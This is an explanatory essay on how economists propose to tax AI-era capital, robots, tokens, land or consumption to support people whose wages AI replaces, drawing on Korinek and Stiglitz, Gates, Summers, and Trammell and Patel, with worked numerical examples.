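# Economists on taxing AI capital to support citizens without work

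## Why governments depend on wages, and Korinek and Stiglitz's case for taxing the winners

Governments in rich countries draw their revenue mainly from what people earn by working, and they spend much of it on people who cannot work or cannot find work. If artificial intelligence could do most paid jobs, income would shift from workers to the owners of machines, so governments would collect less from work while more people needed support. Since about 2017 economists have argued over whether governments could tax those owners to pay for the support, and which tax would do the least damage. Proposals include taxes on robots, on capital in general, and on spending. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2017), Anton Korinek, then at Johns Hopkins University, and Joseph Stiglitz, then at Columbia, gave a theoretical case for compensating workers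 out of the winners' gains.

### How much rests on wages

Capital here means everything productive other than human labor, including robots, chips, data centers and software as well as buildings and land. National income divides into a labor share, which workers receive as pay and benefits, and a capital share, which goes to owners. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts the labor share of American nonfarm business output at 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips 2026) reports a decline from 66.2 percent at the end of 1960 to 53.7 percent at the start of 2026. Most of that fall came before modern AI. It can also continue without anyone losing a job, because pay can grow more slowly than output. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, hours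 worked rose slightly, but real hourly compensation grew only 1.0 percent, compared with 2.1 percent for output per hour.

How much federal revenue comes from labor depends on what one counts. Price and Suresh (2026), in *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, a study for the research organization RAND, added all individual income taxes to payroll taxes (the levies on wages that help fund Social Security and Medicare) and got 84 percent for 2024. The same calculation using the Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review for April 2026* (2026) gives 85 percent for the seven months to April. These taxes raised $2,831 billion of the $3,320 billion total, while the corporate income tax raised $197 billion. But individual income taxes also cover dividends and business profits. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, attribute about a fifth of individual income tax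 to business and investment income, and put labor's share of federal revenue at about three quarters. Wenger (2026), in *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?*, a RAND brief from November, puts it at about two-thirds. Britain relies less on wages. Income tax and national insurance made up 42 percent of its tax revenue in 2024/25, according to Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI*.

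A wage tax can never raise more than total wages. A 30 percent tax on wages raises 15 percent of output if labor receives half of output, but only 1.5 percent if labor receives a twentieth. In the second case, even a 100 percent tax would raise only 5 percent of output. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) proved more generally, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, that the most a labor tax can raise, as a share of output, approaches zero as the capital share approaches one.

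Income that moves from labor to capital is still taxed, but at lower rates. The top federal rate is 37 percent on labor income, compared with 21 percent on corporate income and 23.8 percent on long-term capital gains, according to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026). The rates owners actually pay matter more than these headline rates. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) estimated an effective rate of about 10 percent on new investments that only just cover their cost, and about 28 percent on existing assets and on profits above that level. Assuming that AI income would split evenly between the two categories, they averaged the rates to 19 percent, then lowered the result to 15 percent to account for evasion. The richest fifth of households pay 25.9 percent on their total income.

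Their budget estimates are less alarming than talk of a vanishing tax base. In their most extreme scenario, AI adds a percentage point a year to productivity growth, many people lose their jobs permanently, and all the extra income goes to wealthy owners of capital. After thirty years, federal debt is still lower than it would otherwise have been, by 49 percent of GDP, because the economy is so much larger. If the extra income went to the richest fifth as both labor and capital income, debt would be lower by 94 percent of GDP. The shift to capital therefore costs the Treasury about half of the potential debt reduction, before Congress spends anything on the people who lost their jobs.

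Dynan and colleagues estimated that paying every American $15,000 a year, a little under the poverty line for one person, would cost more than $5 trillion annually, nearly as much as all federal spending today apart from defense and interest. People out of work for years would also earn fewer Social Security credits and so retire on smaller pensions, unless Congress changed the formula. Price and Suresh found that corporate tax rates would have to roughly double to match the rates on labor. They also noted that competition could push the price of AI down to its running cost, in which case consumers would gain from low prices but there would be little corporate profit to tax.

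ITIF's *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (2026), a commentary from a technology-policy think tank, disputes the premise. It argues that the tax base would erode only if the labor share fell dramatically and for many years, which it considers highly unlikely because displaced workers find other work. The condition is right, but the reason for dismissing it is weaker, since the labor share has just reached a record low while hours worked were rising. Finding other work keeps people from having no income at all, but it doesn't determine how output is divided between pay and profit.

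### What a tax can take without doing harm

Economists judge a tax partly by its distortions, the changes in behavior it causes that leave the economy with less to share. A high tax might lead a nurse to drop a shift or a company to decide against building a factory.

Whether a tax on capital distorts investment depends on which part of the return it taxes. The normal return is what an investor needs, given the risk, to invest at all. Rent is income beyond what is needed to make an activity happen. Suppose a company will build a data center for a return of 8 percent, and the center yields 20 percent. The company would still build if a tax took half of the extra 12 points, but not if the tax cut its return to 7 percent. A fixed factor is an input whose quantity nobody can increase, such as land or radio spectrum. Its owner's income is the purest form of rent, because a tax does not change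 how much of the input exists.

Korinek and Lockwood listed unimproved land, spectrum rights, datasets that nobody can replicate, and monopoly profits as possible rents in an AI economy. Rent is hard to separate from normal return in real accounts, though, because a very high profit may include the normal return for taking a gamble that usually fails.

### The insurance that workers could never buy

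Korinek and Stiglitz start from an imaginary market in which people can insure themselves against anything before they know whether they will be workers or innovators. They would insure against an invention that destroys the value of their labor, and whoever grew rich from the invention would pay the claims. Technological progress would then make everybody better off. The payments would look like redistribution but would arise from free contracts. On this view, a government that compensates displaced workers provides what a complete market would have provided, and politicians who oppose compensation in the name of free markets misunderstand how an ideal one would work.

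Real workers never had the chance to buy this insurance. They, or perhaps their ancestors, would have needed to buy it before anyone took AI seriously. Once the threat is plausible, the premium is already high, and having to pay it is itself a loss. Insurers cannot easily write a contract on something that nobody has invented yet. The natural sellers are the future winners, who know far more about the technology than the buyers. An innovator who had signed away all the gains from success would also have little reason to innovate.

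This last difficulty applies to taxes too, as Korinek and Stiglitz acknowledge in a footnote. They answer that Bill Gates would very likely have founded Microsoft even if he had been told at the outset that the government would take half of his returns above $10 billion. That is hard to disagree with for a fortune of that size, but the example is much weaker evidence about a tax on ordinary company profits, and they offer no measurements.

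Whether the winners can compensate the losers in practice depends on how much redistribution reduces output. Korinek and Stiglitz draw a curve showing the best combinations of well-being for entrepreneurs and workers that the economy can reach. An invention pushes the curve outward. If the government can redistribute without reducing output, it can pick any point on the new curve, including some that leave both groups better off, which economists call a Pareto improvement. If taxes lead people to produce less, the attainable curve can fall inside the old one around the starting point. No transfer can then fully compensate the workers without leaving the entrepreneurs worse off than before the invention. Workers who fight the technology in that situation are behaving rationally, and Korinek and Stiglitz say the same of the Luddites, the English textile workers who opposed automation two centuries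 ago.

Korinek and Stiglitz acknowledge that they cannot rule out redistribution being costly. They think this is less likely than not, partly because governments can change patent law and competition policy as well as taxes, and partly because of their model of who receives the gains from AI.

### What an added machine does to wages

The model has one equation:

Y = F(K, H + M)

Y is output, K is traditional capital, H is human labor and M is machine labor. Adding H and M together makes them perfect substitutes, so a unit of machine labor does exactly what a unit of human labor does. M is also capital in the broad sense, but the model keeps it separate from the buildings and equipment that labor works with. F has constant returns to scale, so doubling every input doubles output. Under competition, each input earns its marginal product, the output that one more unit would add.

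Under these assumptions the payments to labor and capital use up output exactly. Writing L for all labor, H + M, with w for the wage and r for the return on a unit of capital:

Y = w·L + r·K

Now add one small unit of machine labor. Output rises by w, and the owner of the new machine receives w. The newcomer has taken the whole of the increase, so whatever happens to everyone else's income must sum to zero:

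L·Δw + K·Δr = 0

Labor has become more plentiful, so the wage falls and Δw is negative. Capital has become scarcer relative to labor, so its return rises by just enough to balance the equation. The owners of capital gain what existing labor loses without doing anything to earn it.

To see the size of the effects, suppose output is Y = √(K·L), with 100 units of capital (K) and 100 units of human labor (L). Output is 100, with half going to workers and half to capital owners. Then 300 units of machine labor arrive.

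| | Before | With 300 units of machine labor | After a transfer of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Workers | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| Owners of existing capital | 50 | 100 | 75 |
| Owners of the machines | 0 | 75 | 75 |

If machines double output but halve total wages from 50 to 25, a 30 percent wage tax raises 7.5 instead of 15. Transferring 25 from the capital owners' gains to workers would restore the workers' original income and still leave the owners better off than before the machines came.

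The zero-sum rule is exact only at the margin, which is why capital gains 50 in the table while workers lose only 25. With the first machine, workers lose about a quarter of a unit and capital gains about the same amount. Later machines reduce the earnings of earlier machines as well as of people, and across all 300 that accounts for the other 25 of capital's gain.

The example also assumes that the machines cost nothing to build or run. If those costs used up the entire 75 that the machines' owners receive, net output would be 125 instead of 200. The transfer would still work, because the money comes from the owners of existing capital, not from the machines.

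### When capital catches up, and when it cannot

High returns attract investment, so K will not stay at 100. If it grows to 400, in step with total labor, the wage returns to its old level and workers again earn 50 without any transfer. Output has also reached 400, so their share is now an eighth, but they have lost nothing in absolute terms. Korinek and Stiglitz regard this outcome as not too bad if workers care about what they can buy and not about how they compare with others. However, they cite research finding that the stock of complementary capital can take decades to adjust.

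Korinek and Stiglitz (2018) point out in *Artificial Intelligence, Worker-Replacing Technological Change and Income Distribution*, slides for a conference in Washington, that once a machine can replace a worker, the cost of using the machine sets the wage. That wage could be less than a person needs to live on.

The outlook is also worse if production needs an input that nobody can make more of. Suppose K in the example is land, fixed at 100, and machine labor grows to 9,900 units. Output is 1,000, of which human workers earn 5, machine owners 495 and landowners 500. As machines multiply, demand for the same land pushes up its price, and the gains go to its owners. Workers also suffer as tenants, because richer people outbid them for housing near city centers.

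Yet workers are easiest to compensate in this case, because taxing land does not reduce the amount of land. In the example, a 9 percent tax on landowners' income would bring the workers back to 50, though they would need more than 50 to cover their higher rents. With traditional capital and 300 machines, the required rate was 25 percent. Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that even technology that replaces workers outright can leave everyone better off, as long as a government can tax the rents of fixed factors.

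How widely this argument applies depends on which scarce factor limits growth. In the slides they name land and energy. Energy is less convincing, because people can build more power stations and, according to the 2017 paper, humanity uses about 0.1 percent of the energy the earth receives from the sun. It is some comfort that in their simplest case without a fixed factor, where there is no land rent to tax, wages do not fall in the long run.

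### Patents and a capital tax together

A government may be unable to make clean transfers from winners to workers. For that situation Korinek and Stiglitz propose combining two imperfect tools, the length of patents and a tax on capital. A longer patent encourages people to invent worker-replacing machines, and it keeps prices high for longer before the invention enters the public domain. Both effects hurt workers. The tax on capital distorts investment, but it raises money for them. A worker's income is then

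I = w + τ·K(τ)

where τ is the capital tax and K(τ) is the amount of capital that owners supply when they face it. As long as the supply of capital does not respond too strongly to the tax, the government can allow some patent protection, and so some innovation, and still raise enough to keep workers from losing. Looking at growth over time, they find that the best combination generally leaves innovation running at a positive rate.

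The condition about supply is hard to meet, because losing capital hurts workers in two ways. The government has less to tax, and wages fall because each worker has less capital to work with. If the tax drives away a fifth of the capital in the table above, human wages drop from 25 to about 22, capital income drops from 100 to about 89, and the tax rate needed to bring workers back to 50 rises from 25 percent to 31 percent. The higher rate may drive out even more capital. The response might be modest for the world as a whole, but it is much stronger for a single country whose investors can move abroad.

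### Finding the windfall

The argument is clearest for capital that already existed when the machines arrived. Taxing its extra income doesn't change the decision to invest in it, because that decision has already been made. Korinek and Stiglitz mention only in parentheses a caveat that deserves more prominence, which is that a government must be able to tell previously installed capital, which earns the windfall, from new capital, which a tax would deter. A company that owns ten warehouses, refits four and builds two more reports a single profit, which doesn't separate the income from old and new capital. Buildings and equipment also wear out, so a tax confined to old capital would have a shrinking base. Extending the tax to all capital would reach the normal return on new investment and discourage that investment.

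The windfall also has to be unexpected. That was true of much capital in 2017, but it does not fit a data center from 2026 well, because the investors paid for it in the hope of profits from AI and could allow for a future tax when deciding how much to build. A government might surprise owners once, but afterwards every investor would have reason to expect another such tax, even if ministers promised otherwise. This is much less of a problem for land, because a buyer who foresees a land tax offers less for the plot, but the amount of land stays the same.

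Innovators' income includes some of the 75 in the table, and Korinek and Stiglitz would tax the part of it that is rent. They note that society has a claim on this rent anyway, since public money paid for much of the research behind AI. The rents are real when only a few people have the skill to innovate, or when one firm has monopolized a market. But if anyone can try, competition drives the expected rent to zero, and the fortunes of a few winners make up for the losses of the many who failed. Taxing the winners without giving anything back to those who failed would then discourage people from trying. Korinek and Lockwood face the same problem, because a tax that isolates rent must treat gains and losses symmetrically, which is difficult.

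All of this assumes that the government wants to collect the taxes. Korinek and Stiglitz place the politics outside the scope of their paper, calling it a complementary question and maybe a harder one, but they do discuss it briefly. Where workers are a majority, they argue, innovators as a group would be wise to share their gains to keep the public from turning against innovation. But each innovator has little reason to share, because his own contribution to inequality is small and he can gain by lobbying for a tax exemption. During the industrial revolution, employers had an interest in public schooling because they needed skilled workers, and wages eventually rose with skills. Owners of sufficiently capable machines would not need skilled workers. Korinek and Stiglitz warn that in a political system dominated by money, these owners may use their growing wealth to resist redistribution,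 and that workers would have little reason to believe a promise to start sharing once the innovators are rich enough.

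## Bill Gates's robot tax and the economists' replies

Korinek and Stiglitz looked for income that a government could tax without discouraging investment. The best-known proposal, from Bill Gates, is instead to tax machines that replace workers, partly in the hope that firms will adopt them more slowly.

### What Gates proposed in 2017 and 2026

Gates described the idea to the news site Quartz in February 2017, and Delaney published the transcript in *Bill Gates*. Gates argued that a factory worker who does $50,000 worth of work pays income tax and Social Security tax on the earnings, so if a robot takes over, "you'd think that we'd tax the robot at a similar level." He did not explain how to calculate the tax. A robot has no salary, so the tax office could charge the firm what the dismissed worker used to pay, a percentage of the robot's price, or a percentage of the profit it brings in.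 Payroll taxes alone on a $50,000 salary come to $7,650 a year, half from the employer and half from the worker.

Gates expected robots to take over warehouse work, driving and room cleaning within twenty years, and thought they would become able to replace workers in many such jobs at about the same time. He thought slowing adoption somewhat would let governments find out which communities suffered most and which transition programs worked. The revenue would help pay people to look after the elderly, teach smaller classes and help children with special needs. His 2017 proposal was therefore to fund other jobs, not to support people without work. He thought there was plenty of work left that only people could do well, and that government would have to organize it because businesses would not do enough for people on low incomes. If machines could do that work too, the tax might still raise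 money, but his plan for spending it would no longer make sense.

Nine years later, in *The choices we make about AI now are critical*, Gates (2026) proposed taxing AI tokens as well as robots. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and AI companies commonly bill by the token. *Bill Gates wants to tax robots* (Pringle, 2026) quotes a new argument from the essay, that the tax code already favors machines. An employer pays payroll tax on a worker's earnings but can usually write off the cost of a robot right away.

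The write-off is the weaker half of this complaint, because firms deduct wages right away too. The payroll tax, however, does favor machines over workers. With the employer's 7.65 percent, a worker on $50,000 costs the firm $53,825. A machine that does the same job for $52,000 a year is cheaper for the firm but not for the country, since the only saving is in tax. Charging the machine the same $3,825 would remove the bias without making the economy less productive. Arguing along similar lines in Chicago Booth Review's *How Taxing AI Could Save Jobs* (2026), the economist Raghuram Rajan suggests a tax on the tokens a firm uses, starting low and rising with experience. Cutting payroll taxes would also remove the bias, but governments would lose the revenue.

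Gates also added a stronger safety net to the retraining that the tax would pay for. He wants the help to reach people who lose their jobs, people whose hours or wages fall, and the places where the losses are concentrated. He would design the tax to spare purely beneficial uses, such as making medicine cheaper. *Notes on Bill Gates' AI manifesto* (Alexander, 2026) describes a companion idea, a class of "Human Reserved" jobs that nobody may automate. Gates admits he doesn't know who should choose these jobs or how to stop companies from cheating.

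Gates has since repeated the proposal in both firmer and softer forms. *Bill Gates has a plan for AI taking human jobs* (The News International, 2026) reports that he told the journalist Ezra Klein in September that companies should pay an equivalent payroll tax on automated work. An open letter to Congress followed on December 4. According to *Bill Gates wants new Congress to make AI a top priority* (Fried, 2026), the letter's recommendations include tax laws that favor human employment and preparation for job losses, with the Great Depression and the COVID pandemic as benchmarks. *Bill Gates hands Congress 7-step AI plan* (Marsano, 2026) reports that the letter warns that some jobs will disappear permanently but asks lawmakers only to consider a tax change.

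### Summers's reply

Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, answered the 2017 version within weeks in *Robots are wealth creators and taxing them is illogical* (Summers, 2017). He agreed with Gates that job losses were a grave problem but rejected nearly everything else. He saw no logic in singling out robots, since boarding-pass kiosks, word processors and mobile banking also save labor, and vaccines destroy jobs in medicine by preventing disease. He doubted that experts could separate labor-saving machines from those that make workers more useful, and doubted even more that the Internal Revenue Service could.

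Taxing tokens instead of robots helps with part of this, because AI providers already count tokens to bill for them, whereas no one has an agreed count of robots. But different models split the same text into different numbers of tokens, so a token is not a fixed quantity of work, and a firm that runs a model on its own computers receives no bill to tax. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* quotes one skeptic who asks what counts as one robot and how anybody could identify one token. A token tax also would not address Summers's deeper worry, because a nurse who uses a model to treat more patients would pay the same tax per token as a firm that uses it to close a call center.

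Summers's main objection was that the tax could reduce total output. If 50 people can build robots that do the work of 100, a high enough tax would stop them from doing so. Without the tax, the country gets the output of 100 people from the labor of 50, and the other 50 can produce something more. Even if those 50 never worked again, there would be as many goods as before to share. Summers concluded that it is better to build the robots and protect the displaced workers through taxes and transfers. He compared Gates's tax to trade protectionism and added that, in an open world, it would tend to push production offshore.

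The robots make it possible to support the 50, but they don't ensure that it happens. Somebody still has to pay for the transfers through a tax that may itself reduce output. If the only alternative is no help at all, the displaced workers could reasonably prefer a robot tax. Summers did not name the tax he would use instead. He listed as remedies retraining, wage subsidies for groups with severe employment problems, infrastructure and possibly public jobs. Like Gates at the time, he was mainly thinking about how to get people into other work.

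He also gave a reason against even a small robot tax. Innovators capture only a little of the benefit of their inventions because competitors copy them, so the case for subsidizing machines that embody new ideas is as good as the case for taxing them.

### Bessen's objection, as of 2017

James Bessen, an economist at Boston University's law school, denied that automation was causing a loss of jobs that a robot tax would need to offset. Bessen and Cianciolo (2017) argued in *Bill Gates Is Wrong That Robots and Automation Are Killing Jobs* that automation was raising employment in most industries because it made things cheaper and people bought more of them. Cash machines cut the number of employees in an average urban bank branch from 20 to 13. This made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and from 2000 the number of tellers grew by 2 percent a year.

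Bessen's longest example is the textile industry. Between 1810 and 1910, machines replaced 98 percent of the labor needed to make a yard of cloth, yet the number of textile workers grew. Cheaper cloth explains only part of that growth. Cloth consumption per person rose tenfold, but with each yard taking a fiftieth of the labor, the labor used per person still fell by four-fifths. The American population also rose from about 7 million to 92 million, and without that increase the industry would have needed fewer workers. Once people had plenty of clothes, lower prices no longer increased cloth sales much, and Bessen reports that the number of cotton textile workers fell from 400,000 to 16,000.

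This 2017 view concerned machines that took over part of a job. A new branch still needed tellers because the cash machine could not do everything they did. If AI can do the whole job, higher demand leads to more AI rather than more hiring. In 2026, Rajan still expects higher demand to create some new jobs, but this depends on people keeping some tasks that machines cannot do as cheaply.

### How high a robot tax should be

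Economists then used formal models to work out the best rate. They started from a 1971 theorem by Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, which holds that a government with enough other taxes should not tax the goods that firms use to make other goods, even if all those other taxes cause distortions. Robots are such goods, so under the theorem the best tax on them would be zero. *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017) shows how the theorem can fail.

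Their model has two occupations. Robots replace routine workers and make non-routine workers more productive. The government wants to help routine workers but can see only people's earnings, not their occupations or hours. Suppose routine workers earn $20 an hour and non-routine workers $50. A routine worker makes $800 in a 40-hour week. If the government tops up anyone who earns $800, a non-routine worker can work 16 hours, make the same $800 and collect the money. That limits how generous the government can be. Suppose a robot tax then changes the two wages to $22 and $40. The routine worker now makes $880, and the non-routine worker needs 22 hours to match it. Cutting hours to collect the top-up is less tempting, so the government can afford a larger one. The tax also reduces output, because firms use fewer robots than they should.

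In the full version of the model, in the paper's 2020 revision, people choose an occupation before they start work and cannot change it later. Rebelo and colleagues find that the best robot tax is 5.1 percent in the decade from 2018, 2.2 percent in the next and 0.6 percent in the one after that, compared with an estimated 1.8 percent under the 2017 tax law. The tax drops to zero once the workers who chose their occupation before the plan began have retired, because younger people can still train for non-routine jobs and generous treatment of routine workers would give them less reason to. But the plan works only if governments keep to it, and in every later decade a government that cares about routine workers who can no longer retrain will want to tax robots again.

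Their reason for the tax differs from Gates's, as they point out. In their model, automation raises output and total tax revenue, so there is no lost payroll tax to replace.

Costinot and Werning (2018), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, reach a similar answer with fewer assumptions about how production works. They assume that the government can tax labor income on a sliding scale and tax firms that use the new technology at a flat rate. The best flat rate depends on how much one more robot changes wages at different points of the income distribution, which other researchers have measured. One study they used found that in the United States between 1990 and 2007, an extra robot per thousand workers lowered wages by about 0.4 percent. Dizikes (2022) reports in *Should we tax robots?* that they used such evidence to calculate a tax of 1 to 3.7 percent of a robot's value.

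On a $100,000 robot, that tax comes to between $1,000 and $3,700, far below what Gates seems to have in mind. If the robot replaces one $50,000 worker for ten years, a tax matching the worker's payroll taxes alone would cost the firm $76,500. Werning said people who want a steep robot tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off."

They also show that the best rate may fall while automation spreads and inequality rises, because the rate depends on the effect of the next robot, not the damage already done. In an economy full of robots, one more may hardly change wages, so discouraging it does little for equality and still reduces output.

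Both models assume an economy in which people still work. Rebelo and colleagues assume that some jobs become better paid as robots spread, and that young people can train for them. Costinot and Werning measure the benefit of the tax by its effect on wages, using evidence from a period when nearly all adults who wanted a job could find one. In both models, a robot tax helps workers by narrowing the gap between high and low pay. If hardly anyone earned a wage, there would be no gap to narrow, and the only reason for the tax would be the money it raises, which other taxes can raise too. The 1 to 3.7 percent range therefore doesn't show how heavily a government should tax machines to support people without earnings.

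### Layoffs that cost other firms their customers

Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas (2026) give a newer argument for taxing automation in *The AI Layoff Trap*. A firm that replaces a worker with AI keeps the whole saving, but the worker then spends less, and most of the lost sales fall on other firms. The first firm has no reason to consider those losses.

Suppose ten equal firms sell to one another's workers. One of them replaces a $50,000 worker with AI that costs $45,000, saving $5,000. The worker then spends $30,000 less, and the firms lose 20 cents of profit on each dollar of lost sales, or $6,000 altogether. The firm's own share of that loss is $600, so it gains $4,400 from the layoff and goes ahead. The ten firms together lose $1,000, and the worker is worse off too. If all ten firms do the same, they all end up worse off. A tax of $5,400, equal to the other nine firms' losses,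 would make the firm keep the worker. Economists recommend the same kind of tax for pollution.

The example works only if the AI is just slightly cheaper than the worker. If the AI cost $10,000, the firm would save $40,000, far more than the $6,000 in lost profits, and the firms as a group would gain from the layoff.

The argument also depends on the money once paid in wages going unspent. The $45,000 that the firm pays for AI and the $5,000 it saves are both income for somebody. If the people who receive it spent it all at the same ten firms, sales would not fall. Rich owners tend to save more of their income than workers, but part of what they save pays for new data centers, which is also spending. A central bank can also cut interest rates when demand is weak. The argument is strongest when layoffs come faster than these adjustments and the people laid off stay out of work for long.

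The form of income support affects how much business other firms lose when a worker is laid off. Unemployment benefits replace part of the lost wage, so the worker's spending falls less. A universal payment raises spending overall, but spending still drops just as much with each layoff. Either way, a tax that prevents layoffs collects nothing from the layoffs it prevents, so it is a poor way to fund support for people without work.

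### The AI taxes on offer in late 2026

In October, Elena Patel and Aparna Mathur surveyed the field in Brookings' *Taxing artificial intelligence* (2026). The same month, Ramzanali's Vanderbilt University paper, *34 Ways to Tax AI* (2026), sorted the options by who would pay.

| Group | Number of taxes | Who would pay | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centers | 10 | Operators, owners, investors, cloud providers | Property, electricity and water charges |
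| Chips | 2 | Data center operators, importers and exporters | Computer equipment tax, chip tariff |
| Data | 3 | Model makers, platforms, data brokers | Data tax |
| AI companies and products | 10 | AI companies and firms that use AI | Token tax, robotaxi tax, windfall profits tax |
| Automation | 4 | Employers | Robot tax, layoff tax |
| General reforms | 5 | Businesses, investors, wealthy people, heirs | Value-added tax, wealth tax |

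Few of these taxes fall on machines themselves. The robot tax and the two chip taxes do, as does the property tax insofar as it covers the servers as well as the building. A token tax falls on the use of a machine. A layoff tax falls on dismissals, so nobody has to define a robot, but a firm could avoid it by not replacing people who leave, and a new firm that never hired anyone would owe nothing.

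Taxes on tokens or revenue have the practical advantage of not depending on profit. Ramzanali points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia are very profitable and received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025.

Critics of taxing computing power repeat Summers's point about output. The economist Brian Albrecht argues that taxing data centers discourages the investment that makes AI cheap. His *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* compares such a tax to taxing ladders to protect people who climb trees with their bare hands, when one could make ladders cheap and tax the coconuts. ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) traces the idea back to Gates and also rejects it. Korinek and Lockwood want any AI tax to distinguish services for final users from productive investment.

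By June, proposals in Congress ranged from token taxes to an excise on data centers' energy use, according to Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026). Senator Ron Wyden later proposed a data center excise to help affected workers and communities, and limits on tax benefits for new centers. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, complained that lawmakers had started choosing a tax before deciding what it should do.

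Two of the bills would spend the revenue differently. Representative Greg Casar's AI Tax and Work Protection Act would tax tokens and spend the money on housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). This is close to what Gates wanted in 2017. Senator Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act has a broader tax and would pay the proceeds directly to Americans or use them as Congress decides, according to Thomson Reuters' *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. Unlike Casar's plan, direct payments would not depend on there being jobs that people can still fill.

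## Tax capital or tax consumption: Trammell and Patel, Korinek and Lockwood

Direct payments to people without jobs need revenue that holds up if wages fall. Taxes on particular machines or AI companies could supply some of it, but the two broadest tax bases are what people own and what they spend. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford University, and Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast host, argue for a worldwide tax on what people own, at rates that rise with wealth. Korinek and Lockwood would tax spending first, and AI capital only if machines come to use up much of what the economy produces.

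### Why inequality used to correct itself

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality keeps growing unless wars or spendthrift heirs interrupt it, because rich people save more of their income and earn higher returns. From 1980 to 2010, for example, the largest American university endowments earned the highest returns, since a big fund can hire better managers.

Trammell and Patel accept both facts but think Piketty was wrong about the past. When owners add capital faster than the workforce grows, each worker earns more and each unit of capital earns less, just as a third hammer adds little for a worker with two hands. Suppose capital of 100 earns 10 percent and its owners double it. If the return drops to 4 percent, their income falls from 10 to 8, and capital and labor are gross complements. If the return drops only to 9 percent, their income rises to 18, and capital and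 labor are gross substitutes. Piketty's spiral requires the second case, in which the return holds up as capital grows.

Most of the evidence indicates that it did not. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies found that capital does not readily substitute for labor, at least in the United States. Among technologically advanced countries, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. Piketty's contrary evidence was that Britain and France had both less capital relative to output and a lower capital share in the middle of the twentieth century. Trammell and Patel reply that both countries regulated capital unusually heavily at the time, and that the pattern may disappear if one leaves out housing and accounts properly for depreciation.

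Full automation would stop rising wages from limiting inequality. Trammell and Patel define full automation as a state in which machines can make every good or a close substitute for it, and capital is plentiful. People may still work, even for high wages. But robots that need no human labor stay useful as they multiply, so capital's share of income approaches 1. If one family's fortune then grows at 6 percent a year and another's at 4 percent, the ratio between them grows almost sevenfold in a century.

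American households would enter such an economy with very unequal wealth. In 2023 the wealthiest 1 percent held 54 percent of publicly traded stock, the next 9 percent held 39 percent, the next 40 percent held 6 percent, and the bottom half held 1 percent. On average, a household in the top 1 percent owned about 2,700 times as much stock as one in the bottom half. About half of poorer Americans' wealth is in real estate, and an ordinary house adds nothing to a robot factory's output. Many of the fastest-growing AI firms are private, which keeps small investors out. Private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent.

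### A tax on capital, and what it costs

If all income came from capital and people owned it as they now own stock, the bottom half would receive 1 percent of national income. A flat 20 percent tax on that income, paid out equally to everyone, would raise their share to 10.8 percent. That might support them very well in a rich economy, but the largest fortunes would still grow faster than the rest. Trammell and Patel also want to prevent that, so they propose a steeply progressive tax on capital itself. The tax would have to be global, because owners could otherwise invest in countries without it.

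They admit that it would slow growth, and by more than a capital tax does today. Growth in rich countries now comes mainly from better technology, so lower saving leaves a country somewhat poorer without slowing it forever. In a fully automated economy, output is proportional to capital, and the growth rate is

g = s·A − δ

where s is the share of output that people save, A is yearly output per unit of capital, and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year. With A at 0.5, saving at 40 percent and depreciation at 10 percent, the economy grows 10 percent a year. If a tax cuts saving to 30 percent, it grows 5 percent. After thirty years its output is a quarter of what it would have been, though still more than four times what it was at the start.

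Trammell and Patel would tax large inheritances especially heavily and subsidize small ones, possibly starting with a payment to every newborn. They argue that people care less about money for their heirs than about money they will spend themselves. Around half of what people leave behind is money they had not spent because they died earlier than planned, so taxing it should do less to discourage saving. They also consider requiring the rich to spend a minimum amount, which they concede amounts to a 100 percent tax on saving above some level.

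Trammell and Patel would tax land and natural resources more heavily than other capital, partly because nobody can move them abroad. But owners of natural resources receive only about 5 percent of world income, and nobody will want to own a field if the tax on it exceeds its rent. In Korinek and Stiglitz's model, land rents could compensate workers because the model allowed land a large share of income. A tax on city land could raise more than 5 percent of world income today, but part of that land's value comes from people needing to be near one another, and robots would need this less.

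A land tax capped at 5 percent of output would not cure inequality, but it might still raise enough to support people without work. If output grew fivefold, 5 percent of it would equal a quarter of today's output, about what federal, state and local governments in the United States now collect in taxes.

### Taxing what people spend

At a capital share of 95 percent, a 50 percent wage tax yields only 2.5 percent of output. Korinek and Lockwood's ceiling on wage-tax revenue, R, also allows for people working less when the tax rises:

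R/Y = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

α is the capital share, and ε measures how strongly working hours respond to take-home pay. If ε is 0.5, the maximum falls from 40 percent of output to 4.9 percent as the capital share rises from 50 percent to 95 percent.

They turn to taxing consumption because a constant consumption tax does not penalize waiting to spend. Suppose a saver has $1,000 that will grow to $1,100 in a year. With a 25 percent consumption tax, the money buys $800 worth of goods now or $880 worth next year, so the saver still gains 10 percent by waiting. With a 50 percent tax on capital income, the saver can spend $1,000 now or $1,050 next year, a gain of only 5 percent. Over twenty years, the capital income tax reduces what the saver can spend by about three-fifths, while someone who spends the money at once pays no tax.

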